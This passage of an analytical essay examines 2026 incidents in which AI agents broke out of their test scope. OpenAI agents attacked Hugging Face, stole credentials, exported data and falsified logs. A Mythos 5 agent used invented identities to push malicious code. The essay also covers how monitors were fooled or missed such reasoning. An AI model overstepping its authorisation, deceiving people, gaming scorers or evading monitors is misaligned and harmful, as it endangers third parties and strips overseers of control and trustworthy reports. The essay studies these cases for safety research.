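The agents also retained what they had learned despite OpenAI's attempts to remove it. Staff erased the first board's notes on July 6 but did not change the research model's weights. OpenAI had trained that model while the first board was in use, and the model's agents built a new board within a day of starting the July tests. Training had probably made them more likely to think of a shared board, so they could rediscover the method without the old notes.

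On July 13, agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for the package server. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key material in the server's storage, along with code for using it, and regained administrator control. The earlier agents may not have meant to help later ones, but the stolen key and code they left behind made another model's agents more capable.

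Agents also exported some of the material from OpenAI's network. Between July 9 and July 13, they stored credentials, data and attack tools in somebody's account on an outside service, using a password they had found exposed online.

### What the agents wanted

METR concludes that agents were motivated to increase the "generic capabilities" of what they called the collective. The phrase comes from METR's paraphrase of one agent, which reasoned that such capabilities could be useful to its peers. OpenAI likewise found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and instead pursued access, information and credentials that might help the group. One said it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

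To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
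| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the collective | 21 |

Agents had between three and four of these reasons on average, though METR did not have time to check the labels in detail. Almost every agent wanted something that would help it pass the test, and about two-thirds also wanted infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for many purposes. This is roughly what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, since agents with different tasks sought the same kinds of resources. It supports the thesis only modestly, because all the agents were trying to pass the same test and were reading one another's messages.

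OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' main motive. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to ExploitGym, and its technical report still described them as looking for solutions online. METR found that most were more interested in how to trick the scorer. It judged that about 60 of the 100 agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and that about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts.

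METR's explanation fits the July attack better. By July 11, the agents could generate the flag for any task, and many were confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they hoped that Hugging Face held information about this check. OpenAI partly accepts this explanation in its shorter account, where it says that worries about the scorer kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag. OpenAI's description fits better in May, when agents were looking for missing files. The two motives are hard to separate, because a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution or show how the scorer had judged that attempt.

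The disagreement matters because the two motives lead to different stopping points. An agent that only wants a solution can stop when it finds one, while an agent that wants to understand a hidden scorer can always look for more on the next server. The interest of the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines had become quite open-ended. It reasoned that old logs might contain something new even if every earlier attempt had failed, and that it could "help broader ecosystem".

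The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed on the first night by submitting the one they had generated, and the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

### How the agents treated rules

Many of the agents knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agents that thought the attack was an intended part of the test, but it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part in it.

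The agents paid close attention to the rule that they should use only the named weakness, mostly because they expected the scorer to fail them for breaking it. They found a way round the rule within hours and spent the following days trying to make the result look legitimate. This is very close to treating a rule as an obstacle. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found falsified entries, all of them small and obvious tests, in about 7% of the transcripts.

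An agent could set aside its doubts when another agent gave approval. One agent paused after recognising that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Vaid's agents similarly copied cheats marked as accepted, but the "GO" came from an agent with no authority to give it. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training in collaboration might explain why agents followed such messages.

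Some agents held back. OpenAI quotes one that saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's machines and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and put the idea to the board. It dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person.

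Strangely, these agents would break into a company but refuse to send one polite email. The agent that vetoed the email objected that it would be unwanted and manipulative, whereas an agent that cared only about penalties should have asked whether anyone would punish it for sending the email. METR also found that the agents rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people, so fear of exposure does not obviously explain the refusal. The agents seem to have kept some values of their own, but other agents' approval and the hope of passing the test often outweighed them. Such refusals were unusual, though, and OpenAI does not say how many agents made them.

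No agent in METR's transcripts tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anybody and did not look for one. A few instead reported their concerns on the message board to the agents causing the problem.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to its own training, which had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs and observing the outputs. It exploited a weakness to reach the original library, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a website that didn't let it set the time. The agent gave itself administrator control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.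 In both cases, training made the agent more likely to do something similar the next time it met an obstacle.

When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model, it found that this kind of probing became more common during training. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which taught agents that working together earned rewards. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without those rewards. Some of the increase might have come from the model getting better at finding weaknesses.

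The agents rarely gave up, which made matters worse. Those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to find and use the board, and OpenAI had given some of them far more reasoning time than its customers can use.

Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to keep looking. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. For a single task, this means that an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

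(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that tasks without a known solution led agents to the board. But agents also work longer on unsolved tasks, so the figure cannot separate the effect of a task being impossible from the effect of spending more time on it.

OpenAI then built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI does not name the model it tested. By July 25 it had stopped running the research model that led the attack, so the result may not apply to that model.

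If the result applies, it counts against the idea that the agents had a fixed goal of gaining capability. An agent with that goal would ignore an instruction to stay within its task unless it thought that disobeying had become riskier. A better prompt is still not enough protection for a test of this size. Suppose one agent in ten would break into other systems under the original conditions. A hundredfold reduction would leave one in a thousand, or about ten agents among 10,000, and a single agent found the credentials that hundreds of others used.

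OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring system it now runs on models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests.

### How closely the agents match the definition

The July agents most resembled a capability-maximising agent in what they exported and how they treated rules, but their objective was different, because they wanted access and credentials mainly to pass a test. The founder's successor had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in attacking Hugging Face, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. An agent that valued access for its own sake would still have had reason to continue.

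The agents that risked their own runs also don't closely resemble an agent that wants capability for itself. They behaved more like agents that wanted the group to become more capable, whichever member benefited. But much of what they learned by taking those risks was about a scorer, which would be of little use to anyone not taking the test.

What the agents exported included notes, tools and credentials, but neither OpenAI's report nor METR's describes any agent copying a model's weights. OpenAI lists the data, source code and credentials that agents took from Hugging Face and others. This does not prove that no weights were copied, because OpenAI does not explicitly rule it out and METR did not investigate the full extent of the breach. OpenAI's own models may have been in the most danger on July 19, when agents had administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 secrets, such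 as keys and passwords, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them.

The way the attack on Hugging Face ended is better evidence that the agents had not escaped. METR identified the eleven agents that did most to coordinate the attack, and all of them had stopped running by early July 12. Activity then fell sharply, although Hugging Face had not yet locked anyone out. If those agents had set up working copies of themselves elsewhere, the copies could have continued the attack. The attackers had tools and data on outside machines, but the models still ran on OpenAI's computers.

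## Company audits and other incidents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could have switched them off at any time. But a developer can only switch off agents it knows are running, and an agent could start extra copies of itself on company chips without anyone noticing. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A few months before the attack, METR studied whether agents inside four AI companies could start one.

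### METR's audit of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared a good deal of non-public information about how they used and monitored agents. METR sorted its findings into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

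METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it explains that agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going once the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

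The agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which an agent would need to stay hidden.

Monitoring was also a larger obstacle than it first appeared. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours describes his job as imagining he was an evil Claude and trying to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But he had planned this in private notes, and METR judged that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had covered the notes too. The companies' best models had no equivalent of private notes because they could not work through long problems without writing out their reasoning. METR therefore thought models at the time would find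 it very hard to do what he did.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR considered real incidents, the incentives in the companies' training and the companies' attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and gave little weight to benchmarks of how often models misbehave.

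A capability-maximising agent would probably seek long-term power, so this is evidence that METR had not come across one. METR still thought agents had a motive for rogue deployments, which don't require long-term ambition. An agent stuck on a hard task might start extra copies of itself just to get more computing power for the task. Those copies might resist shutdown during the task but would have little reason to once it was over.

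METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own capability tests, and companies reported 2 anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened during real use. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security company Irregular, describes two similar cases. One agent doing a routine task gave itself full administrator privileges without asking, and another collected access tokens, including one it had identified as another user's.

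In 25 of METR's 44 cases, the agent both overstepped and deceived. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe its tests of each model. That share probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to help score how severe the cases were, including seven from that model's own system card.

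The participating companies had considerable influence over what the public learned from the audit. A company could withdraw unannounced until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR itself left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. Still, a company is more likely to withdraw or remove details when the findings are bad, so the public version could look somewhat better than the full findings.

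### The UK institute's July test

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, agents attacked outsiders again, this time during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which seven models had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything to get online. None tried to attack AISI's own systems.

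In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they were not entirely independent, because some agents used what others had left behind.

The most serious run involved a Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files, some containing harmful code. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm but concluded that in several cases only human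 vigilance had prevented success.

One agent also exported capability on a small scale. It left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. Agents in tests by two different organisations had now passed on access through unapproved channels.

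UK AISI attributes the behaviour to persistent agents working on a hard challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not specifically told them not to deceive people on the internet, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

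An agent might attack a real person because it mistakes that person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI investigated this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

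The model attacked even in situations where it could say that real people would be harmed. Its belief that its targets were simulated therefore looks, at least some of the time, more like a justification for attacking than the reason for it.

The replays were simulations, however, so a model that treated its targets as simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems sensible, since a model that concludes for bad reasons that its targets are simulated could do the same outside a test. The risk grows as people leave models to work unsupervised on long tasks, a trend that AISI points to in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

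Anthropic published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company considered the model's behaviour severe.

### Four other attacks by Claude models

Claude models had also broken into real systems during Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic (2026) analysed four such incidents, one from January 2026. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

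In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register an account there, and it wanted a phone number to get one. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number. When that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The money, phone number and email address were instrumental goals, which the model pursued for the sake of a test.

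Anthropic at first explained the incidents as operational failures and said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. By then, its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the original transcripts, often after editing the evidence the models saw.

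| Model | How it regarded its target | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation | Stronger hints that the target was real changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | It concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped | It usually carried on attacking, so stopping may have been luck |
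| Claude Opus 4.7 | It knew the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack | It attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised it |

Opus 4.7 behaved roughly like an agent that had misread the limits of its task, since signs that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference to its behaviour. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse, because fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them single pieces of evidence from the incident without the rest of the transcript. It seems the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often when that meant giving up on the task.

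When told that no outside observer would see its answer, Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit that it might have caused harm. This is close to what one would expect of an agent that hides its motives. But its answers were inconsistent in general, and Anthropic found only weak evidence in its internal activity that its private beliefs differed from its answers.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the assigned task. It found no goals beyond that task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. In some cases, the models tried to stop the exercise. These findings are reassuring about the four incidents, but they don't cover AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 edited its record to look harmless.

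Anthropic also found a weakness in the kind of monitoring that METR's audit had relied on. Its new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore reveal a plan that the model recognises as harmful, but fail when the model has already concluded that the plan is harmless.

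In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside its stated limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. It did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and more training on good behaviour reduced it. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably makes models more prone to such reasoning. However, Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe.

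### Models that reason about their own training

Bostrom and Omohundro would predict that a model with a goal lasting beyond a single task would try to protect that goal from training. Such an attempt would make the goal easier to recognise. A capability-maximising agent might protect its goal by following safety rules during training, so that its developers saw no need to correct it. To recognise this strategy, the developers would have to know how the model reasoned about its training.

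OpenAI examined "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how somebody might be testing or scoring it. By the end of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training or in a safety test. Models can also misjudge what a test rewards. For example, a model might recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that obedience earns the reward, and obey. This would look like indifference to safety even though the model was trying to pass the test.

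### An agent that retrained its own model

An agent can also change its own weights if someone gives it the tools. Irregular's September 2026 paper, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, describes a controlled experiment in which the same freely downloadable model ran both a coding agent and the application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated ordinary requests into an invented query language and initially scored zero. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training.

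The agent decided that the shared model was the problem, retrained it and deployed the new version, which every later copy of the agent would use. Capable models suggested retraining even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, although they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update.

Agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the application's own code. The second finding suggests that they chose retraining mainly because it looked like a good way to finish the job. An agent that wanted a more capable model for its own sake would still have had a reason to retrain it when an easier fix was available.

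The agent also showed no obvious concern about being changed. This would be strange for an agent that protected its goals, because retraining can have unintended effects. Irregular showed that retraining by an agent could remove a model's learned refusal of certain requests. A retrained model could also absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. The model stayed inside the same system, so this was not capability export. But anyone who later copied the weights would also have copied the information, and a search of the agent's saved files might not find it.

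### Base rates, missing cases and motives

We can't infer from these incidents how often agents behave like this. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The first figure is so low partly because most of the transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach the internet, while the second is so high partly because AISI gave the agents internet access and a reason to attack. Neither figure is limited to occasions when an agent could have gained something by breaking a rule, as a useful rate would be.

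METR says it can't rule out that companies missed or did not report much more severe incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed the January break-in because it overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. AISI's agents had been acting against outsiders since July 25, but its security staff noticed only on July 28, when an agent sent data through an anonymity network.

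*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. They posed as one of its administrators by copying the username and swapping one letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for many months before it became public in September 2026.

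These gaps make METR's failure to find power-seeking less conclusive. Suppose one in fifteen cases of serious misbehaviour involved a bid for long-term power. A random sample of 44 cases would still contain none about 5% of the time:

(14/15)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.05

METR's catalogue is also a selective sample. METR chose the most interesting cases of cheating from its own tests, and companies decided which of their incidents to publish. An agent that hid a lasting goal well would be especially likely to be missing.

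An agent's motives are difficult to establish even with the whole transcript. Anthropic's reruns showed that changing an agent's situation and seeing whether it acts differently is more informative than reading its explanation. Investigators could, for example, give an agent the answer to its task halfway through an attack and see whether it stops. But even this test could mislead. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they could already generate their flags, because they were worried about the scorer. An investigator who didn't know about that worry could easily have concluded that they wanted access for its own sake.
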